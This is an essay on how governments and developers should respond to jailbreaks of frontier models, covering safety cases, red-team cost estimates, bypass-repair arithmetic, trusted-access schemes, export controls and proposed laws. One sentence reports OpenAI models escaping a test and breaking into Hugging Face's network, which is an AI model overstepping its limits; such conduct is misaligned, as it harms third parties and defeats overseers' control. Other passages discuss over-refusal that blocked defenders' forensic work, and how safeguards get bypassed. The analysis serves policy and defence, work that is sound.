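The September system card reports no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 and no evidence of a critical one for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. The second claim is weaker because Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is easy to find and use as well as universal. A universal jailbreak that took experts months to develop might not count as critical.

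### Three conclusions from the same fact

Anthropic concluded that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt all frontier releases. This is a sound objection to such a rule, and it applies to universal jailbreaks as well, though Anthropic didn't take it that far. If people will eventually find a universal jailbreak in every model, then recalling each model that has one would in time remove them all. The argument rules out bad standards but doesn't supply a good one. Anthropic accepts that there should be one, since in the same statement it supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases.

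A stricter view is that a developer should release a model only if it would be acceptable with its safeguards removed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. In a control case, the developer accepts that it can, but argues that safeguards will stop people from misusing it. Under the stricter view, only an inability case can justify a release.

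This standard doesn't require anyone to predict how clever attackers will be. It also covers dangers other than jailbreaks, such as a thief or an employee taking a copy of the model without its safeguards, which Bowen and colleagues give as one reason to test the unrestricted version. It is clearly the right standard for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

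The standard is very demanding for other models. Fable 5 would probably have failed it before Amazon tested anything. In one of Anthropic's tests, the unrestricted version wrote a working exploit for flaws in Firefox in 88.4% of attempts, versus 8.8% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models might have failed too, since OpenAI treats all three as "High" in both cybersecurity and biology.

The stricter view would also have prevented a lot of harmless public use. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the switch to a weaker model. The view's main weakness is that it gives no credit to imperfect safeguards, even one that takes a skilled team a week to get past and would stop most criminals. The view is most persuasive when one success could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because stopping most attackers is then not enough.

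A middle view is that safeguards can justify a release if they make misuse sufficiently slow, costly and easy to detect. Anthropic described its aim for Fable 5 in similar terms. This view is the most reasonable of the three, but it is useful only if someone can say how slow and costly misuse must be.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to justify a release. In its example, a developer has a model that would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer sets a yearly limit on expected harm from misuse and has to show that releasing the model would add less than that. The attackers in the example have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

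The calculation needs three sets of inputs:

- Experts on the threat estimate how many people attempt the attack each year, how long they are willing to persist, how likely they are to succeed without the model, and how much damage a success would do.
- Tests of the unrestricted model help the experts estimate how much it would raise a novice's chance of success, and how many harmful requests he would make per day.
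- Red-teaming shows how long it takes to get those requests past the safeguards.

The developer then works through five steps.

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need.
2. A red team tries to get the protected model to answer them. The developer records the time this takes and grades each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the unrestricted model would give.
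3. If a tester does something that would get a real user banned, the developer adds the time needed to obtain a new account, which a separate team has measured.
4. The developer combines the testers' results into a curve showing how much time it takes to get any given number of requests answered.
5. It adds that time to the time a novice would need with an unrestricted model, and estimates how many novices would persist for that long.

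Finally, the developer multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, much as Anterola and colleagues did for cyberattacks. It does this once for a world without the model and once for a world with the protected model. The difference between the two results is the risk the release adds.

An invented example shows how safeguards affect the calculation. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack that requires answers to 120 harmful requests, and each person who gets all the answers has a 10% chance of success. With an unrestricted model, the work takes 60 days and half of the people persist that long, so five attacks succeed each year. The red team finds that getting 120 requests past the safeguards takes another 90 days. Only five people persist for the full 150 days, so successful attacks fall to 0.5 a year. If 0.2 attacks a year would have succeeded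 without any model, the release adds 0.3 successful attacks a year with the safeguards, compared with 4.8 without them.

A universal jailbreak that anyone could use immediately would remove the 90 days and bring the number of successful attacks back to five. If every request takes the same effort, a narrow jailbreak for ten of the 120 requests would save only about a week, and few extra people would finish. It would be more serious if those ten requests accounted for most of the 90 days. The method can therefore express the difference between a universal and a narrow jailbreak in expected attacks, which a severity scale does not do.

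The developer also has to keep the estimate up to date. In the example, it continues red-teaming after release, pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets. If the estimate approaches the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Clymer and colleagues tested this deadline by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their illustrative figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices needed the model's help for a long time. A developer that acted within one month would therefore have been in time.

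The argument is much weaker for attacks that take only a few days or a few requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem to future work. This matters for Fable 5 because hacking can be fast. Even a human expert would need only about 20 hours to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company. Officials who feared that the jailbreak had made such attacks possible had good reason not to wait a month. The method works better for biology, where a novice would have months of laboratory work ahead.

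The example also covers only novices. Lutnick's order cited the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. These services have far more money, skill and patience than novices, so a developer would need a separate argument about them, based on testing by a much stronger red team.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, many of which come from expert judgement. They also acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, such as the assumption that the number of attempts stays the same after someone publishes a jailbreak, when publicity could attract more attackers. Developers can allow for such errors by choosing cautious figures, but overly cautious figures will cause repeated false alarms. Even so, critics can challenge a stated number of attempts or hours more easily than a general assurance that the safeguards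 are strong.

### Finding bypasses and closing them

The speed of repairs matters as much as the strength of the safeguards. Suppose attackers start looking for a new bypass as soon as the developer closes the last one. Then:

share of time a bypass is open = days to close it ÷ (days to find it + days to close it)

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers take 30 days to find a bypass and the developer takes three days to close it. Attackers would then have a working bypass about 9% of the time. If they took only one day to find each bypass, they would have one 75% of the time. Closing each bypass in one day would reduce these figures to about 3% and 50%, which shows why quick repairs cannot fully make up for safeguards that attackers can break in a day.

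The time to find a bypass depends on how many people are looking. If 30 teams search independently and each needs 30 days on average, the first may succeed in about a day. A red team's result can therefore make a model look much safer than it will be after release, when thousands of people start trying.

Repairs can take longer than three days, and outsiders cannot always confirm that they worked. Anthropic announced its classifier for Amazon's technique 18 days after the shutdown. If each new bypass took 30 days to find and 18 days to repair, the model would have an open bypass more than a third of the time. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since Anthropic was also negotiating with the government and the model was offline. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify the final version.

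The calculation leaves out several things that could make the danger larger or smaller:

- Closing a bypass does not take back the answers that attackers have already obtained. If one answer is enough, a single open day may do all the damage.
- The developer can only start a repair once it knows about the bypass. An attacker who keeps his technique secret may be able to use it for months.
- An open bypass may unblock almost everything or only one harmless task.
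- Monitoring may catch an attacker while the bypass is still open.

### When a jailbreak undermines a release

If a release depends on strong but imperfect safeguards, a jailbreak does not by itself show that the developer was wrong to release the model. A jailbreak matters most if it contradicts a claim that justified the release. Anthropic made at least three such claims about Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

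| Anthropic's claim at release | What would contradict it | Evidence by the end of June |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 | A jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to do something Opus 4.8 cannot | Opus 4.8 matched everything in Amazon's report, according to Anthropic |
| The classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts | Experts who get through sooner | AISI got answers to single questions within hours, but not complete long tasks |
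| Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak for long tasks | A jailbreak of that kind | AISI had made progress towards one, but nobody had reported one |

Anthropic never claimed that nobody would find a narrow jailbreak, so as far as the published tests show, Amazon's technique did not contradict Anthropic's claims. It did, however, get the model to produce an exploit, which the safeguards were meant to block. AISI's result weakened the case for release more, because it cast doubt on how long the classifiers could withstand experts. Anthropic published that result on the day it released the model, so officials did not need Amazon's report to know that the safeguards were vulnerable.

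The comparison with Opus 4.8 was the most important of the three claims. Anthropic based it on tests that repeatedly triggered the classifiers. In one set of exploit-writing tasks, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. But nobody in these tests tried to evade the safeguards, so the claim held only as long as no jailbreak gave users access to the abilities they blocked.

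The Firefox tasks would have been a good way to check this in June, because the unrestricted model did much better on them than Opus 4.8. If testers using Amazon's technique had got Fable 5 to succeed far more often than Opus 4.8, the results would have refuted Anthropic's main claim and given the government a much better reason to act. If the technique had failed on these tasks, officials would have had good evidence that a patch was enough.

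A jailbreak can contradict a safety claim only if the claim is specific. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies should state in advance how well their safeguards must perform once a model reaches a given level of danger, and commit to pausing if the safeguards fall short. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, but it is hard to tell whether a company has kept commitments this vague. For example, OpenAI writes that GPT-5.6's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. Unless a developer also says how much risk is acceptable, no jailbreak can clearly prove such a statement wrong.

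### Publishing results with and without safeguards

Outsiders can judge such claims only if they know how a model performs both with and without its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues note that tests with safeguards give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, because testers cannot try every jailbreak invented later. One of Anthropic's partners tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single cyber requests, yet AISI's experts got such answers within hours. Tests without safeguards come closer to the worst case, but they too may miss some of what a model can do.

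The most a jailbreak of Fable 5 could release is the difference between its results with and without safeguards. With safeguards on, it performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, which on its own might suggest that a jailbreak could expose very little. Its success rate on Firefox without safeguards is 88.4%, and a reader who saw only that figure might assume that every jailbreak released a powerful hacking tool.

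Companies have not always published test results both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues reviewed earlier reports and found that Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards, Anthropic had tested Claude 3 and 3.5 only in a version that seldom refused, and OpenAI had tested o1 both ways. Because full results might help attackers choose a target or copy a method, Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies publish at least whether a model crossed set thresholds, and give the sensitive details to approved government bodies.

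The Fable 5 system card is an improvement because it includes both kinds of result. However, Anthropic based most of its red-teaming on tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would show that the safeguards had worked and not that the task was too hard. This is a sensible way to test safeguards, but it cannot show whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything that older models lack. Developers would also have to publish how a jailbroken model performs on tasks that only the unrestricted version can do.

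## What does restricting access achieve, what does it cost, and who should decide?

A jailbreak may undermine the case for releasing a model without showing which restriction to choose, since each restriction stops different attackers and burdens different users.

| Restriction | Whom it stops | Whom it burdens | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Attackers who rely on the reported technique | Users whose harmless requests resemble it | Attackers find another technique |
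| Wider blocking | Attackers who cannot get past a broader classifier | Everyone who works on the blocked subject | A new jailbreak gets past the classifier |
| Identity checks | Attackers who cannot pass as legitimate professionals | Professionals without recognised credentials, and people who need privacy | Attackers steal an account, recruit an insider or jailbreak the public version |
| Limits by nationality | Foreigners who cannot borrow a citizen's account | Foreign staff, customers and allies | Domestic criminals keep access, and foreign spies set up front companies |
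| Withdrawal | Everyone, while it lasts | Everyone | Attackers switch to another model |

### What wider blocking costs

A patch for a jailbreak often blocks some harmless requests too. Fable 5's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique but also wrongly flags routine coding more often, and Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

Even an accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than malicious ones, because so few requests are malicious. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites a wrongful refusal rate of about 0.5% for an earlier Anthropic system. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier with that error rate catches 99% of the malicious ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, or roughly 50 harmless for each malicious one.

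When Fable 5's cyber classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a user blocked by mistake loses only the difference between the two models. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read Amazon's report, thinks that difference matters. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. She adds that every US developer is now under pressure to block too much, to avoid becoming the next target of export controls.

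An incident in July suggests that refusals can hurt defenders. OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which five senators including Mark Warner sent to the administration in August about its restrictions on AI models, reports that Hugging Face had to rely on a Chinese model to investigate because US models refused too much of the forensic work. The senators did not name the models that refused, so this is evidence against overcautious safeguards in general, not against Fable 5's new classifier.

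A broad block can also widen access if the alternative is no release. Anthropic says that without its near-total block on biology, it would have had to delay Fable 5 by weeks or months. Since the August update, the model has given more help with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic says this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

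Developers can also narrow a block later. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards, partly because the model is now allowed to look for software flaws. But users have to put up with the broader block until the developer learns how to make it more precise.

### Checking who is asking

Because the text of a request seldom reveals who is asking, Wybitul, a researcher at ETH Zurich, proposes that developers also use evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity document or a professional certificate. Users can easily lie in a prompt, but these are harder to fake. His version of trusted access has four steps:

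1. Experts divide a sensitive field into categories of content according to risk.
2. For each category, the developer chooses a check that users must pass.
3. Software sorts each answer into a category as the model writes it.
4. If the user has not passed the check, the system refuses. In borderline cases it may put the answer through an extra safety review first.

In Wybitul's biology example, anyone can get basic knowledge, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and some questions about viruses require a biosafety certificate. One aim is to stop attackers who break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Models with present safeguards tend to answer such questions one at a time, but his system would refuse them unless the user had passed the required check.

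Verifying users' identities can be cheap. Wybitul reports that commercial identity services charge less than $2 per user. He estimates from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But it might affect most of a virologist's queries.

Nobody has tested the whole system, and a jailbreak that tricks the software that recognises restricted content would also avoid the identity check. Wybitul suggests storing restricted knowledge in separate modules of the model, so that an attacker who kept a module from switching on would also lose the knowledge in it, but he says this idea is entirely theoretical. For now, the main benefit of trusted access is that it gives honest professionals another way to get help, so keeping the public version strict does them less harm.

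OpenAI already runs a programme of this kind, called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes its two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the usual outside filters, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for security work. Members must prove their identity, sign legal declarations and accept monitoring. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, which makes it harder for someone else to take over their account.

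OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of requests for advanced hacking work under ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0% under Daybreak Red. For these requests, an impostor would therefore gain little from access to Blue but a great deal from access to Red, so Red needs much stricter vetting. The figures do not show whether the models' answers would work.

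OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra more dangerous in computer security than any of its earlier models. The company planned to extend the advanced cyber features from the first group of testers to Daybreak Blue. It warned that its extra checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether such vetting is fair. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune which organisations were in the first group. Fortune also reports that the company sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so it profits from the applicants it approves. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That aim is sensible, but it probably favours large firms over a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program.

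Trusted access also raises privacy problems because it links real names to requests. A record of every question a scientist asked about a pathogen could interest her competitors, the police and foreign spies. Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would keep such records in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer's own staff would do any human review. This would protect trade secrets, but if the people in charge of a company were misusing the model, they would be reviewing themselves. Anthropic's automated systems would then be the only other check.

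Foreign researchers face a further obstacle. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1 in September, only US organisations could use it, although the company was discussing wider access with the government. A limit like this excludes virologists in Lagos, for example, who may be as trustworthy as those in Boston and closer to the next outbreak. Wybitul acknowledges that some countries have no equivalent of the certificates a developer might require, and suggests approving researchers there individually in the meantime.

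Restricting access by nationality is a cruder check, because most foreigners are harmless and some citizens are criminals. Lutnick's order targeted foreign military intelligence, but intelligence services are among the attackers best able to evade it by recruiting a citizen or using a front company. The restriction works better against ordinary foreign criminals if the developer can verify nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June.

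### When attackers switch to another model

A restriction prevents harm only if attackers cannot get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a share s of would-be misusers switch to another model that is equally useful to them, and the rest give up. Then:

share of the harm prevented = 1 − s

If s is 0.9, the restriction prevents only a tenth of the harm. If the substitute is worse, it prevents more. Let r be how useful the substitute is compared with the restricted model:

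share of the harm prevented = 1 − (s × r)

If 90% of misusers switch to a model that is half as useful, the restriction prevents 55% of the harm.

Nobody has measured these quantities for Fable 5. If Anthropic's tests were right, s and r were both close to 1 for the output Amazon obtained, and the order prevented almost nothing. If the technique had unlocked everything Mythos could do, r would have been lower, and the order could have prevented much more.

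If other models are just as good, defenders who lose access to Fable 5 can switch too. Moussouris argues that attackers carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models, but also that restrictions leave defenders more exposed. Both can be true only if switching is harder for defenders, which it probably is. A bank may forbid its staff to send code to a Chinese model and may take weeks to approve new software, while a criminal can switch the same day.

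Restricting a model can be counterproductive if attackers are more likely than defenders to switch to a substitute. Suppose misuse of a model would cause 20 successful attacks a year, and defenders using the model would prevent 10 others. The government withdraws the model, and 90% of the attackers but only 70% of the defenders switch to an equally good substitute. The withdrawal would then prevent two attacks a year but allow three that defenders would have stopped.

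### Why computer security and biology differ

Defenders in computer security look for the same flaws as attackers, so rules aimed at one group easily hamper the other.

Earlier export controls had this problem. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among dozens of countries, including the United States, to control exports of arms and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", meaning software that can get past a computer's defences. According to Luta Security, the wording was so broad that it also covered people who report flaws, respond to attacks and coordinate repairs. Under the original text, a company under attack could have needed an export licence before sharing urgent technical details with experts abroad. Moussouris was on the US team of technical experts that spent years renegotiating the text, and in 2017 the members agreed on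 exemptions for defensive work.

She draws a similar lesson from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and companies shipped weaker versions to comply. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use the weak encryption.

Both cases are good evidence that broad controls can restrict defenders and take years to correct. They are weaker evidence for Moussouris's claim that restricting models does "nothing to impede attackers", because strong encryption was already available outside the United States in the 1990s, whereas in June 2026 Mythos was probably more capable than anything attackers could get elsewhere.

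Few members of the public need detailed information about dangerous pathogens. Wybitul's figure of 0.85% gives a rough idea of how little most users would lose if developers restricted this information. Researchers would lose much more. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. A model that refused to discuss toxins could not help researchers develop other drugs this way.

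But these researchers are a fairly small group, and many already work in institutions that check their credentials. Developers can vet them more easily than the millions of programmers who repair software, many of whom have no formal qualification in security. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop a verification programme for life scientists, which had enrolled its first participants by September.

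The possible harm is also greater in biology than in computer security, so a restriction can be worthwhile even if most attackers find a substitute. Reducing the risk of an epidemic by a tenth could easily justify asking virologists to verify their identity. In computer security, preventing a tenth of the attacks may not make up for what defenders lose.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government's next intervention came in late June 2026, before a model's release. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The model was not yet public, so the officials cannot have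 been reacting to a jailbreak of the public version.

OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible, according to The Information. From 26 June, customers needed government clearance to use the model (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said publicly that it would have preferred a different kind of release.

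Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The administration then lifted the restrictions, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman describes a "collaborative back and forth" that led to "many changes", and calls the government's technical capabilities "impressive". He had an incentive to speak well of the government, since OpenAI will need its goodwill for the company's next model.

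OpenAI's limited release went much better than the Fable 5 shutdown. It lasted about two weeks, and nobody lost a service they were already using. That is a strong argument for raising concerns before a launch whenever possible. But no law required OpenAI to comply, and it had not failed to meet any published standard. The five senators later asked how officials record their requests for changes to a model and what legal authority they rely on to make them, particularly if they also raise the prospect of export controls.

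### Informal licensing

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable 5 order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic had given officials a preview of its model. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) asks how voluntary the reviews are, given that officials imposed export controls on a company that had cooperated.

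The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". A developer may legally refuse to cooperate, but it has seen that officials can restrict a model they dislike. Cato adds that the industry could not reasonably have expected export controls, because the White House had never said it might use them. A formal licence at least comes with written conditions and usually a right of appeal.

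Government departments also treated Anthropic inconsistently. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, while the Commerce Department had an agreement to test the company's models before release. A developer dealing with both departments would have struggled to work out what the government wanted.

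The senators fear that such unpredictability will drive customers to Chinese models. They point out that shares in a Chinese AI laboratory roughly doubled after the Fable 5 order. This is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but businesses have good reason to avoid depending on a model that could suddenly become unavailable.

One argument for letting officials act informally is that they can move within hours and use intelligence they cannot safely publish. If an attacker were already using a universal jailbreak, a public hearing would come too late. This justifies acting first and explaining later, but it does not justify keeping the reasons from Congress or the developer, which needs the evidence to fix the flaw.

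### Proposals for a formal process

After the June order, Warner told CyberScoop that restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be warranted, but that Congress should set clear and consistent rules for them. In July he introduced the Secure AI Development Act. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most capable models at least 21 days before release, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day.

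Senator Warner's office (2026) describes the bill's testing as mandatory, but it would not amount to a licence, because the agency could only offer guidance and a developer could release the model after 21 days even if the tests were unfinished. The bill also has no procedure for settling disagreements about the results. It would have let officials examine Fable 5 earlier, but its main provisions deal with testing before release, and Amazon reported the jailbreak after release.

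Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants the government to test every frontier model and block the release of any that fails. A bipartisan House bill, described in the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, would instead require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. Audits might improve safeguards over time, but officials would still need a way to decide how to respond when someone reports a jailbreak.

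CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to test reported jailbreaks as part of a permanent process. Through it, the two agencies would also share information across the government and decide what to tell the public. They would meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. CNAS does not say who would have the legal power to restrict a model.

CAISI may not be strong enough for the task. In November, Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reported that the renamed centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff reportedly answered informally to the White House. Head Topics puts its annual budget at $10 million, while Third Way puts it at $15 million and considers that far too little. A technical body that depends on the officials who order a shutdown is also poorly placed to tell them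 they were wrong.

The industry could also regulate itself. Leading AI companies have proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms police themselves. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, who heads the new White House task force on AI, may allow them to set one up. The body could probably afford better specialists than the government can, but companies would be judging their own products and those of their rivals.

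Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can first evaluate the model itself and discuss the problem with the provider. A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in court. The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, about seven weeks after the Fable 5 order. The Act establishes who decides in Europe, but it requires only that a withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate", which gives little guidance on how serious a jailbreak has to be.

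A good procedure could combine the speed of the June order with the checks it lacked. Officials could suspend a model immediately on confidential evidence, but the suspension would lapse after, say, two weeks unless an independent technical body had reproduced the jailbreak and compared its output with that of other models. The comparison takes days, so the deadline is realistic. The developer would see the evidence, under secrecy if necessary, and could appeal. In their letter, the senators ask about most of these elements, including notice, emergency standards and appeals. They also ask how officials will distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness and from a capability too dangerous to leave available.

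### The position in December 2026

Congress has not yet passed such a law. Hess reported in July that the administration had almost finished its review framework (*White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner noted that the framework was still not public (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system.

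Some developers are asking for governments to have more power over them. Two days before the Fable 5 order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to 杨 in *Anthropic CEO：政府应有权阻止、限制高风险新AI模型的部署*. On 30 November he went further, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wants the government to be able to halt development of a model that has become too powerful to contain easily.

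The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes legislation more likely. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules and could veto it. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56, and 290 in the House, where they will have at least 250. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reporting, might attract enough Republicans. In the meantime, the Commerce Department can restrict a model with a private letter, as it did in June.
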